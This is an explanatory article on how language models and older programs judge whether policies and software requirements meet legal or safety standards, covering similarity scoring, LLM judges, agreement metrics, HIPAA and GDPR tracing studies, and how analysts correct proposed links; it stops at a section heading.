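# How Reliably Language Models Judge Whether a Written Policy Meets a Standard

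## What it means for a policy to meet a requirement, and how a judge is scored

Companies publish privacy policies, data processing contracts, technical documentation and other documents about how they will behave. AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test and guard their most capable models. Laws, codes and lists of criteria set out what these documents must contain. Checking a document against these requirements is slow work for lawyers and engineers, and researchers have been trying for well over a decade to automate part of it. Early programs counted the words that the two texts shared. Many recent ones ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, for a verdict with reasons.

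The *policy* is the document being judged, and the *standard* is the law, code or set of criteria it is judged against. A *requirement* is one duty from the standard, small enough for a policy to meet, partly meet or fail.

### One requirement and one clause

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a requirement of about this size. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced AI models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5, a company that signs must ensure that qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. These tests are part of a full risk assessment that the company must complete before it puts the model on the market. The requirement for outside evaluators does not apply if the model is about as safe as an earlier model that already counts as safe, or if the company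 searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and still could not appoint anyone qualified.

A real policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), includes this clause in the part on assessing a model's risks: "Where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors, including governments". According to the rest of the sentence, the purpose is to inform how Google develops and deploys its models.

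A clause is relevant if it is about the same thing as the requirement. This one roughly is, since both concern outsiders and the risks of a new model, and anyone sorting the framework by topic would put them together.

Google's clause does not satisfy the requirement, because "may" and "where appropriate" leave the choice with Google, an external actor can be engaged without evaluating anything, and the clause sets no deadline. Satisfaction is harder to judge than this example suggests, because Appendix 3.5 permits exceptions. A judge therefore has to compare the company's conditions with the permitted ones rather than fail every clause that contains a condition. This verdict also covers only the one clause. A verdict on the whole framework would have to consider the clause together with the other passages where Google mentions external evaluations and outside experts.

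A company's practice can exceed its written policy or fall short of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists third-party evaluations among the additional evidence the company considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. That sentence alone does not commit OpenAI to commissioning an evaluation for every model (the framework has a separate section on input from external experts). But OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent evaluations before deployment since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these included evaluations of offensive cybersecurity and long-horizon autonomy. This account is self-reported, but it is evidence of what the company does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) is an outside assessment that compares the code's requirement with the conduct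 of eight companies, using one named model for each.

A judge that reads only the policy can answer the questions of relevance and satisfaction but not the question of practice, because the evidence for practice is in release dates and evaluators' reports.

Software engineers had to distinguish relevance from satisfaction long before AI companies had safety frameworks. They record *trace links* between related texts, such as a requirement and the part of a design that deals with it. A trace link shows that the design text is relevant to the requirement, but not that it satisfies it. In *Toward Automating Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2009), Holbrook, Hayes and Dekhtyar started from such links and tried to automate the judgment of whether the design satisfies the requirement. Their program split each requirement and its linked design text into phrases, then looked for a counterpart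 to every phrase of the requirement.

Poudel, Lin and Cleland-Huang (2023), in *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*, treat a requirement as satisfied when all its main concepts appear in the linked text. In their example, a thermostat must test itself at startup when someone presses the self-test button. Three linked design statements describe the startup mode, a self-test during initialisation and a time-out. All three are relevant, but none mentions a button, so the design does not fully satisfy the requirement. This criterion is too weak for policies, though it may be adequate for thermostats. The sentence "we may ask an independent body to evaluate the model before release" contains all the main concepts of a requirement for independent evaluation before release, but does not commit anyone to an evaluation.

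### How the three kinds of judge work

The oldest kind scores word overlap. It turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. Guo, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability*, give the usual weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight of a word = tf × log₂(n / df)

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the text, n is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of those texts that contain the word. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in this text and rare in the others. The program then compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, a and b:

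cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

With these weights, the result ranges from 0, when the texts share no weighted words, to 1, when their word weights are in the same proportions.

Suppose the requirement is "An independent external evaluator must evaluate the model before release". In an invented collection of 64 passages, 8 contain "external", so its weight is log₂(64/8) = 3. The other weights in this example are 4 for "independent", 3 for "release", and 1 each for "model" and "must". "Evaluate" gets 6 because the program trims word endings and so counts it twice, in "evaluator" and "evaluate". Programs usually discard very common words first, often including "before", which sets the deadline in this requirement. Changing "must" to "may", which also has weight 1, produces a sentence whose cosine similarity to the requirement is 71/72, or about 0.99. Google's actual clause shares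 only the word "external" with the requirement and would score around 0.1. Neither sentence meets the requirement, although their scores are near opposite ends of the scale.

Synonyms are the other difficulty. Holbrook and colleagues had to build a thesaurus for each subject, using roughly a quarter of the material, so that a program could match "error" with "problem".

Sentence embeddings handle most synonyms. A neural network trained on a large amount of text converts each sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists are still compared by cosine similarity. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) describes how to link software requirements to legal provisions this way. The program splits the document into sentences, encodes each sentence and each provision, computes the similarity of every pair,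 and reports a link wherever the score exceeds a threshold.

Someone has to choose that threshold, and Etezadi and colleagues tried four ways of doing it:

- a fixed value of 0.5;
- the average similarity to examples known to be unrelated;
- the largest gap in the sorted scores (with scores of 0.98, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the cut falls between 0.7 and 0.3);
- a search through the training data for the value that works best.

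The choice of threshold greatly affects the results. On one health privacy dataset, the searched threshold found 57% of the true links, and 68% of the links it reported were correct. The largest-gap rule found 80% of the true links, but only 8% of the links it reported were correct.

Word-overlap programs and embedding programs are both *semantic matchers*, which score how similar two texts are and report a match above a threshold. A high score suggests that the texts share a subject, which is evidence that a policy is relevant to a requirement but doesn't show that the policy meets it. A low score doesn't show that the policy fails, because a contract clause can satisfy a rule and still score low, as Hassani, Sabetzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Legal Compliance Automation*.

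An *LLM judge* grades a policy using a prompt. For the Google clause, the prompt would contain the text of Appendix 3.5 with its exceptions, the clause and preferably the pages around it, and a grading scale that defines "met", "partly met" and "not met". It would also include instructions to give a grade, the words that support it, and a reason. The model generates an answer, and an ordinary program extracts the grade. A good answer would be "not met", citing "may" and the missing deadline. Because the model processes both texts together with the instructions about what counts, a single word like "may" can change the result, but whether it does so reliably has to be measured.

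What an LLM's "yes" means depends largely on the prompt. Guo and colleagues reproduce a prompt that asks the model whether a traceability link exists between two pieces of software documentation. A "yes" to that prompt means only that the two are relevant to each other. The instructions also set the threshold for a match. Etezadi and colleagues told their model to include provisions even where a link was unlikely, and to choose at least one provision for every software requirement. That is sensible when a person will review the list afterwards, but a final verdict on compliance needs a stricter instruction.

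### Scoring the verdicts

Scoring a judge requires an *answer key*, a set of labels that people, ideally experts, have given to the same requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for example, compares LLM verdicts on AI documentation with those of legal experts.

Suppose a standard has 100 requirements and a policy meets 20 of them, according to the answer key. The judge passes 26, and 16 of those passes are correct.

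| | Key: met | Key: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 16 | 10 (false passes) |
| Judge: not met | 4 (false fails) | 70 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the key, here (16 + 70) / 100 = 86%. But a program that always answers "not met", without reading the policy, would score 80%, because 80 of the 100 answers in the key are "not met". The imbalance is far greater in traceability work. Guo and colleagues cite a NASA dataset with 235 high-level requirements, 220 low-level ones and 361 true links among the 51,700 possible pairs. A program that never reports a link would be 99.3% accurate on this dataset.

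*Precision* and *recall* ignore the 70 easy rejections:

precision = right passes / all passes = 16 / 26 = 62%

recall = right passes / all requirements that the policy meets = 16 / 20 = 80%

The remaining 10 of the 26 passes (38%) are false. That percentage is probably the most important number in the example for anyone who relies on the judge, and the 86% accuracy doesn't show it.

Precision also depends on the policy. Keep the judge exactly as good as it is, so that it passes 80% of the requirements that a policy meets and wrongly passes an eighth of the rest. If a policy meets 50 of the 100, the judge makes 40 right passes and about 6 false ones, and precision rises to 86%. If a policy meets only 5, it makes 4 right passes and about 12 false ones, and precision falls to 25%. The worst policies therefore get the least trustworthy passes. (Small numbers are a further difficulty. With only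 20 requirements to find, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.)

The *F2 score* combines the two measures, with four times as much weight on recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 0.75

Etezadi and colleagues favour recall because an analyst can strike out a wrong link faster than find a missing one. This argument works well for trace links but poorly for compliance verdicts, because nobody may look again at a requirement that was wrongly passed. A judge that passed all 100 requirements would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F2 of 0.56 without distinguishing met requirements from unmet ones. One remedy is to measure instead how well the judge finds the requirements that the policy does *not* meet. The judge in the example finds 70 of 80.

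*Cohen's kappa* corrects for lucky agreement between two raters, in this case the judge and the key:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions. The judge's labels are "met" 26% of the time and the key's are "met" 20% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.644. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) = 0.61. The program that always answers "not met" has a kappa of 0.

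With more than two grades, plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so "met" against "partly met" costs as much as "met" against "not met". *Quadratically weighted kappa* charges for the square of the distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here i and j are the two grades as numbers, k is the number of grades, and the sums run over every combination of grades. On a three-grade scale, a miss by one grade counts a quarter as much as a miss by two. Suppose the experts regrade all ten false passes as "partly met", while the judge's verdicts stay the same. The observed weighted disagreement is then 0.065, the weighted disagreement expected by chance is 0.355, and weighted kappa is 0.82. So a judge can have a weighted kappa above 0.8 while more than a third of its passes go to requirements that the policy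 does not fully meet. Anyone comparing kappas from different studies should check which kind they are.

*Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for any number of raters, and it tolerates gaps where a rater skipped an item:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha estimates chance disagreement as the probability that two labels drawn at random from the judge's and the key's combined labels differ. There are 200 labels, 46 "met" and 154 "not met", so this probability is 2 × 46 × 154 / (200 × 199) = 0.356. The observed disagreement is 0.14, so alpha is 1 − 0.14 / 0.356, which is again 0.61. For graded labels, alpha can also weight larger differences more heavily.

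### The answer key and the human baseline

All of these measures treat the answer key as correct, even though the people who produce it disagree. For example, Appendix 3.5 refers to "adequately qualified" evaluators, and two careful lawyers can differ over whether a policy's description of its evaluators is enough. If 5 of the 100 labels are wrong, a judge that gets every case right scores 95%, and a judge can score 100% only by repeating the 5 errors.

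A score therefore needs a *human baseline*, which is how well one qualified person matches the others on the same task. Suppose three lawyers label the 100 requirements separately and their majority vote becomes the key. If each lawyer alone matches the majority about 87% of the time, the judge's 86% is about as good as another lawyer's score. If each matches it 97% of the time, 86% is poor. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so even a human would fall short of a perfect score, by an amount that depends on the task.

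That comparison favors the lawyers, because each of them helped to make the majority and the model did not. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove this advantage by leaving out one person at a time. When lawyer A is left out, the test counts, for every requirement, how many of the remaining lawyers agree with the model and how many agree with A. If B and C both chose "not met" for the Google clause, the model chose "not met" and A chose "partly met", the model wins that item. Ties count for both. Over all items this gives two proportions, how often the model did at least as well as A and how often A did at least as well as the model. A significance test then checks whether the model's proportion exceeds A's minus a small allowance, included because human labels cost more. The procedure repeats for B and C, with a correction for running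 several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the people, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to replace them with the model. They ask for three or more annotators and 50 to 100 items, which is a modest amount of labeling. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one LLM passed with some style of prompt.

The procedure needs the same people to label every item, but experts often have time for only a few long documents each. Omar and colleagues avoid this problem by using panels. For each item, they draw several human labels, replace one with the model's, and compare the alpha of the mixed panels with that of the all-human panels. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if the human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so at the standard panel size alpha may drop by no more than 0.03. Omar and colleagues advise against running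 the test where human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgment for a model to match.

Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so an LLM that can stand in for a lawyer on data protection contracts still has to be compared with safety framework experts before it can be trusted to judge safety frameworks. A pass shows only that the model agrees with the experts. If all three lawyers misread the same exception in Appendix 3.5, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that reads the exception correctly.

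## Tracing software requirements to health privacy and data protection law

Software engineers began using programs to match documents to law well before LLMs existed. When a company builds a hospital records system, its engineers describe what the system must do in hundreds of short statements, such as "the system shall record every change to a patient's file". If a privacy law applies to the product, someone has to work out which statements relate to which provisions of the law. Engineers call this tracing, and the automated version *trace-link recovery*. The program checks every pairing of a statement with a provision and reports those it classifies as linked.

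Engineers call each of these statements a "software requirement". The term is confusing here because the statements are part of the policy being judged, while the duties come from the law's provisions.

### Why law is the hard case

A law and a software requirement may share few words, whereas two documents about the same software usually share names for its parts. A statute has to cover every hospital or every website, so its drafters use general legal terms, while engineers write about screens, passwords and notifications. Etezadi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to stop receiving notifications. The request relates to the right to withdraw consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it does not contain the word "consent".

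A thesaurus might help with some of these cases, but it would not help with another example from Etezadi and colleagues, a software requirement that every user's profile must include at least one charging point. Although the requirement looks purely functional, they link it to the provision on consent because a profile with a charging point can reveal who someone is and where they are. To find that link, a program needs some way to recognize what counts as personal data under the law.

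Training examples are also scarce because companies tend to keep their requirements documents private. Researchers have mostly worked on other kinds of tracing. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, lists 25 studies that link source code to requirements and one that links regulations to requirements.

### Ten health privacy provisions

In 2010, Cleland-Huang and colleagues avoided part of the vocabulary problem by training a classifier on software requirements that people had already linked to each provision, rather than comparing requirements with the words of the statute. A word became an "indicator term" for a provision if it was frequent in the linked requirements, appeared in a large share of them, and occurred in several projects. For instance, "log" could become a strong indicator for a provision on audits even if the statute never used the word. The classifier then scored each new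 requirement by the indicator terms it contained.

Their dataset is still in use. It covers ten provisions from the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), most of them about technical safeguards such as access control, audit controls, encryption and automatic logoff. It contains 1,891 software requirements from ten healthcare documents and 243 trace links, about 1.3% of the 18,910 possible pairs. The links are unevenly spread across the provisions, with 86 for audit controls and 4 for emergency access.

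Etezadi and colleagues, who first posted their study in February 2025 and have since revised it, used this dataset to build and test a semantic matcher called Kashif. They compared 38 existing sentence-embedding models on HIPAA, and the model at the top of a general leaderboard came 16th. They then fine-tuned the best one, continuing its training on examples of the task. Every pair of a software requirement and a provision in the training documents was labelled 1 if the two were linked and 0 if not, and the training pushed each pair's cosine similarity towards its label. Kashif's score is therefore more an estimate of whether people would link the two texts than a measure of their general similarity. This makes 0.5, halfway between the labels, a natural threshold, and it gave the best F2 of the four they tried.

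They tested Kashif on nine of the ten documents, each time training it without the document under test. They excluded the largest document from testing because it holds more than half of the software requirements. The nine documents contain 165 true links.

| Program | Links found | False links | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashif, threshold 0.5 | 111 | 114 | 49% | 67% | 63% |
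| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned 2019 language model | 129 | 784 | 14% | 78% | 41% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 111 | 1,713 | 6% | 67% | 23% |
| Indicator terms, rebuilt from the 2010 method | 24 | 16 | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| Latent semantic indexing, based on word counts | 19 | 202 | 9% | 12% | 11% |
| TraceBERT, made for linking code to issue reports | 15 | 97 | 13% | 9% | 10% |

Kashif beats the best rival by about 22 points of F2. (The paper's text gives the gain as 21, 23 or 34 points in different places, but its table supports 22.) The indicator-term classifier did better than its F2 suggests. It was second only to Kashif at ranking true links above false ones, and would have reached an F2 of about 38% with the best possible threshold, but the threshold that worked on the training documents was wrong for the new ones. Any program that depends on a threshold has this practical weakness, because someone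 who runs it on a new document has no labels for correcting the threshold.

About 85% of Kashif's false links (96 of 113 in the error analysis) involved software requirements that have no true link to any provision. So its main difficulty was recognizing when a statement is unrelated to the law, as most statements in a product document are, rather than telling provisions apart. Etezadi and colleagues tried using a separate filter to remove such statements first. This reduced the false links, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant.

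The averages also depend heavily on one document. iTrust, a web application for medical records, has 35 links to the audit provision, and Kashif found all of them. These make up almost a third of the correct links Kashif found. Without them, its recall falls from 67% to 58% and its precision from 49% to 40%. Kashif did badly on some of the rarer provisions. For transmission security, it found one of five links and reported ten false ones.

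### Four new documents and 26 GDPR provisions

A company that needs a tracing tool usually needs it for a new document and often for a new law. To test this situation, Etezadi and colleagues collected four documents from outside healthcare: a password manager (KeePass), a platform for digital services (WASP), a library data system (Datahub) and a professional networking site (Scrum Alliance). The documents contain 310 software requirements in total. A legal expert helped draw up a list of 26 GDPR provisions that matter for software, and two of the researchers, both experienced requirements engineers, labeled the links between the requirements and the provisions. The labels had never been public, so no language model could have memorized them. The paper does not report how often the two labelers agreed, so the scores below have no human baseline.

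They set aside five software requirements from each document as examples for prompting, which left 290 requirements with 251 true links. The table shows the combined counts for the four documents.

| Program | Links found (of 251) | False links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding matcher, not fine-tuned | 3 | 20 | 13% | 1% |
| Kashif, fine-tuned on HIPAA | 36 | 330 | 10% | 14% |
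| GPT-4o, yes-or-no question about each pair | 33 | 88 | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, short request to list the provisions | 138 | 1,526 | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt with five examples | 211 | 497 | 30% | 84% |

The matcher without fine-tuning found almost none of the links in these documents, although it was the best of the 38 on HIPAA. Kashif found two thirds of the links on HIPAA, but an average of 15% across these documents. That is still roughly three times what it would have found by picking the same number of pairs at random, so its training on HIPAA helped a little.

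The new law is probably only part of the reason for the drop. The subject matter also changed, the number of provisions rose from 10 to 26, and different people drew the links. Two of the documents consist of user stories ("as a member, I want to...") rather than "the system shall" statements, but the format explains little of the drop, because Kashif's recall was also only about 17% on the two conventional documents. One likely cause is that the HIPAA provisions concern technical safeguards, which engineers write about in similar words, while much of the GDPR list concerns people's rights over their data.

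The last row of the table shows the study's second method, RICE_LRT, which is a prompt for GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model of 2024. The prompt describes all 26 provisions and adds a code for "no link". It then gives five software requirements from the same document, with their correct links and the reasons for those links, and tells the model to consider indirect connections. For each new software requirement, the model returns a list of provisions and a reason for each.

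On KeePass it found 45 of the 57 true links and reported 107 false ones:

precision = 45 / (45 + 107) = 45 / 152 = 30%

recall = 45 / 57 = 79%

F2 = 5 × 0.296 × 0.789 / (4 × 0.296 + 0.789) = 0.59

Recall averaged 84% and F2 averaged 61% across the four documents. For each software requirement, an analyst using the tool would review two or three suggested provisions instead of 26, and would have to reject about 70% of the suggestions.

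Some of the false links arise because the prompt requires at least one provision for every software requirement, and many requirements have no matching provision. This also makes the study's 88% "success rate" hard to interpret. The study counts a requirement as a success if the model listed all its true links, with or without extra ones, so any list passes when there are no true links. At least 32 of the 73 KeePass requirements have no true link, so at most 41 have one, yet the study counts 61 successes. In at least 15 of those successes, every suggestion must have been wrong.

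The study also lacks a comparison with a simple program that links every software requirement to the right of access, the provision that accounts for about 41% of the links in the answer key. Without processing any text, this program would have a precision of 37%, a recall of 41% and an F2 of about 40%. It would beat Kashif and every prompt except RICE_LRT, the best of which reached an F2 of 27%. RICE_LRT is clearly better than the simple program, since it finds twice as many links, but its lead is much smaller than the comparison with the other prompts suggests.

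Those other prompts also used GPT-4o, and their F2 scores ranged from 12% to 27%. None of them included worked examples, while RICE_LRT had five from the same document, so careful wording may not account for the difference. With only two examples, RICE_LRT's average F2 was still 56.5%, so the number of examples matters little beyond two. Etezadi and colleagues did not test their prompt without examples or establish which parts of it account for its higher scores.

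Repeated runs gave fairly stable results. The researchers ran the prompt with five random seeds at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words). The average F2 was between 59.3% and 61.1% at temperature 0, and between 56.9% and 59.5% at 0.5. The headline figure of 61.1% is therefore the best of ten runs, although the seed was an arbitrary choice and the worst run was only about four points lower. At temperature 0, the number of correct links for KeePass ranged from 41 to 46, so an analyst who runs the tool twice can get somewhat different lists.

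Some of the "false" links may be defensible. Etezadi and colleagues point out that the GDPR is broad and that several rejected suggestions could be relevant in context. One of their examples is less convincing. KeePass opens a database only if a key file is present, and the answer key links this to the provision on security. GPT-4o added the right of access, on the grounds that the key file controls who can get in. But the GDPR's right of access lets people find out what data an organization holds about them. The model seems to have conflated two meanings of "access", and an engineer without legal training could easily accept its fluent explanation.

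### Later prompts and newer models

In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) reran the RICE_LRT prompt on the largest HIPAA document, which Kashif's tests had left out of the rotation. It has 1,064 software requirements and only 78 true links. Recall was still 81%, but precision was 8% and F2 was 30%. Much of the low precision is probably due to the prompt, which tells the model to choose at least one provision for each requirement. A program that suggests exactly one provision for each of the 1,064 requirements can be right at most 78 times, a precision of 7%.

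Their own prompt is much shorter. They tell the model it is an expert in software traceability, name the domain, present one requirement with one provision, and ask for a yes or no. The prompt also includes two worked examples, one linked pair and one unlinked pair, which a program picks from the labeled data to be as varied as possible. This prompt reached 41% precision, 84% recall and an F2 of 69% on a held-out part of the same document. F2 was 57% with two randomly picked examples and 62% with none.

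A yes-or-no question about each pair did poorly on the GDPR documents and well on this HIPAA document, while the long prompt did the opposite. True links are far rarer in the HIPAA document, which favors a cautious prompt, and its ten provisions are closer to the language engineers use. The HIPAA links have also been public since 2010, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Neither result is much help in predicting which prompt would work better on a third law.

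Small changes in prompt wording can have large effects, and these differ between models. While developing their prompt on NASA documents, Alturayeif and colleagues changed the question from whether a design element fulfills a requirement to whether it "directly" fulfills it. With GPT-4o mini, precision rose from 38% to 49% and recall did not change. A prompt containing the same word led Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to reject nearly every pair. Its F2 was 7%, compared with 40% with a prompt written for that model.

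All the LLM results on HIPAA and the GDPR above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, which today's models far surpass. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, together with DeepSeek-R1, but on a task that didn't involve law. The models searched some 80,000 chat messages for those related to nine development goals of the Rust programming language. Nobody had a complete list of the true links, so the researchers checked only the top five results of each search, and we don't know how many links the models missed. In the pilot, links that looked plausible often had to be checked against the surrounding discussion.

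Current models would very likely beat GPT-4o's 61% on the GDPR documents, but the size of the improvement is a guess. A better model might not confuse the two kinds of access. It would still lose precision if the prompt demanded a link for every statement, and it could still disagree with the two people who made the answer key.

### Why a car maker's tool reached 98.9%

One result from the car industry is much higher than these numbers, mostly because the task is different. In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, checked trace links between two levels of automotive requirements with 98.87% accuracy.

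The documents describe when a car should store or clear an error code. A typical high-level requirement is that a module must set the code if it stops receiving a certain message. The matching system requirement lists the messages whose absence sets the code. Engineers had already linked the two sets of requirements, and the tool had to find the links that were wrong. Its prompt tells the model to check only whether the system requirement covers the message or signal named in the high-level one. This is close to looking up a name in a list, and it doesn't require deciding questions such as whether a charging point is personal data.

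All the text comes from one project, and the high-level requirements follow four templates. For each link, the tool searches the other 2,131 links that people had already labeled, retrieves the three most similar valid links and the three most similar invalid ones, and puts them in the prompt as examples. There are only 48 system requirements, so each has more than 40 labeled links on average. Without examples, the same model was right 79.6% of the time. A fixed set of 16 examples raised that to 97.5%, and retrieving similar ones added about one more percentage point.

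High accuracy is also less impressive here because 1,913 of the 2,132 links were valid. A program that always answers "valid" would score 89.7%, and the model without examples did worse than that. With retrieved examples, the tool accepted about 7% of the invalid links, which is good but less striking than its 98.87% accuracy.

Niu and colleagues provide the human comparison that is missing for the GDPR documents. Their two annotators reached a kappa of 0.96 with each other before they settled their differences. The tool's kappa with the final labels works out to about 0.94, so on this narrow question it agreed with those labels nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

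They also tested the tool on wording it had no examples of, by retrieving examples only from the other three templates. Accuracy fell only to 97.13%, but the share of invalid links that the tool passed rose to about 25%. The small drop in accuracy therefore understates how much less useful the tool became for catching bad links. The new wording also came from the same project, so this was a much smaller change than moving from HIPAA to the GDPR.

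Their second experiment, in which the tool looked for links the engineers had missed, is the closest match to the legal task. Simple rules about error types, conditions and shared message names first cut the candidates from about 61,000 unlinked pairs to 1,919. The model then proposed 502 links, and 85.5% of them were correct. All 73 incorrect links had the same cause: the model mistook a message in the triggering condition for the message that mattered. There is no recall figure for this experiment.

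### What a link leaves undecided

The legal tracing scores above measure only whether a program links a software requirement to the relevant law, so they would be the same even if every linked requirement were unlawful. For example, a program gets credit for linking the requirement "The system shall delete a user's data three years after the user asks for deletion" to the GDPR's right to erasure. The requirement breaches that right, because the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay.

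It is not entirely clear what a link means in this work. The charging-point requirement is linked to consent although it contains nothing about asking for consent, so the link must mean that the provision applies. But Etezadi and colleagues also describe a fictional taxi app that collects personal information without asking for consent. They treat the link to the consent provision as missing because the requirement doesn't include consent, and they warn that this may be a breach. Here a link seems to mean that the requirement does what the provision asks. The difference matters to someone checking compliance, because a link in the first sense raises the question of whether the company has complied, while a link in the second sense partly answers it.

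A prompt can also make a test of relevance look like a test of compliance. For the HIPAA document, Alturayeif and colleagues asked the model whether the software requirement *satisfies* the regulation, but they scored the answers against trace links. A "yes" for a requirement that concerns encryption but falls short of the rule would count as correct, so the 69% doesn't measure how well the model judges satisfaction.

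Missing links are just as ambiguous. Ten of the 26 GDPR provisions, including the right to object and the rules on children's data, have no link in any of the four documents. These provisions may not apply to the products, or the engineers may have forgotten them. Someone has to look at the product and the law to find out.

Recording the links between requirements and legal clauses from the start is one way to avoid guessing at them later. The system in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) derives software requirements directly from GDPR clauses, so an engineer can select a clause and see everything derived from it. These links show where a requirement came from, but not whether it captures the clause correctly or whether the finished product follows it.

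*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a similar tool for the AI Act, and experts did rate each generated requirement against the legal wording it cites. They did not rate whether the citations covered the right parts of the Act or left any out. The evaluation also left open whether the requirements fit the actual software. Of 18 requirements sampled for a hiring tool, five named source code files that none of the experts had opened.

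## What happens when people check the machine's proposed links

Researchers who build tracing tools expect an analyst to check the output. Etezadi and colleagues ask GPT-4o for a reason with every link so that the analyst can decide whether to keep the link. Alturayeif and colleagues expect the analyst to discard false links and benefit from true ones that a person working alone would have missed. Both plans depend on people removing false links and keeping true ones.

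### Eighty-four students and 23 links

The main experiments on this predate LLMs. They began with 26 students at California Polytechnic State University and the University of Kentucky. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) added seven more, and *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) reported on a total of 84.

The students had to link the 32 requirements of a small Java code formatter to its 17 tests. The answer key contains 23 links out of 544 possible pairs. Several of the researchers reviewed the key link by link until they agreed.

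Each participant received a table of proposed links whose precision and recall the researchers had set in advance. Participants had about an hour to delete links and add missing ones. Some used tracing software and others worked on paper. The researchers scored the corrected tables against an answer key. Nobody started with an empty table, so the experiments can't show whether starting with proposed links helps at all.

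The results below are grouped by whether the starting table's precision and recall were above or below 50%. The starting averages are calculated from the final averages and the average changes.

| Starting table | People | Precision, start to end | Recall, start to end | F2, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% to 64% | 31% to 65% | 29% to 64% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% to 53% | 72% to 61% | 51% to 58% |
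| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% to 61% | 29% to 53% | 40% to 51% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% to 73% | 72% to 64% | 72% to 65% |

People mostly made the best tables worse and improved the worst ones. A typical table in the last row started with 16 or 17 true links and about 5 false ones. After an hour of checking, it had about 15 true links and still about 5 false ones. Individual results varied widely, and some people improved a good table.

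The second row is the most relevant to tools that favor recall, such as the GPT-4o prompt that found 84% of the GDPR links at 30% precision. Participants who checked tables like this cut the false links from roughly 35 to 12 or 13, but they also removed two or three true links, and F2 rose by only 6 points. This only partly supports the usual argument for favoring recall, that a reviewer can easily remove the false links.

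None of the 84 participants reproduced the answer key, and they disagreed about the right table. But each of the 23 true links was found by at least one participant.

### Did the bad tables help?

Analysts who started with less accurate tables improved them more but did not end up with better ones. Those who started with the worst tables finished with an average F2 of 64%, and those who started with the best finished with 65% and the highest precision of any group. Dekhtyar and colleagues conclude that lower starting accuracy leads to better performance by analysts, but this is true only of the improvement, so a company would gain nothing by making its tool less accurate.

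Some of the pattern would have appeared even if everyone had ignored the table. If they had all done the work from scratch and scored 60%, those who started at 29% would have "gained" 31 points and those who started at 72% would have "lost" 12. This resembles regression towards the mean, but the usual cause, luck in the first measurement, is absent because the researchers set the starting scores. Consistent with this explanation, starting precision and recall together account for 29% of the variation in how much F2 changed, but practically none of the variation in final F2.

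The more reliable finding is therefore that the quality of the starting table made little difference to the quality of the final one. That is still a problem for assisted tracing, because someone who starts with a good table should be able to hand in a good one.

One possible reason is that participants corrected the tables towards their own idea of a link, which differed from the researchers'. Follow-up work found that many people had confirmed the same false links, so the answer key itself may be debatable. Participants also seem to have had a sense of how many links there should be. Group averages ranged from about 9 to about 52 links in the starting tables, but only from 20 to 27 in the final tables.

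The researchers also tested 11 other variables, including tracing method, university, experience, confidence and time spent. Only the effort people said they had put into checking the proposed links had a statistically significant effect. The 14 who reported checking almost every link finished with 45% recall, against 65% for those who reported less checking.

This is weak evidence that careful checking does harm. The study tested 11 variables against six outcomes, and about three of those 66 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Four were, all for this variable and on overlapping outcomes. Experience made no measurable difference, but every participant was a student, so we can't infer that an experienced lawyer would do no better. The students also earned the same extra credit however well they did, and they worked on a single small dataset.

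### Slow decisions and second thoughts

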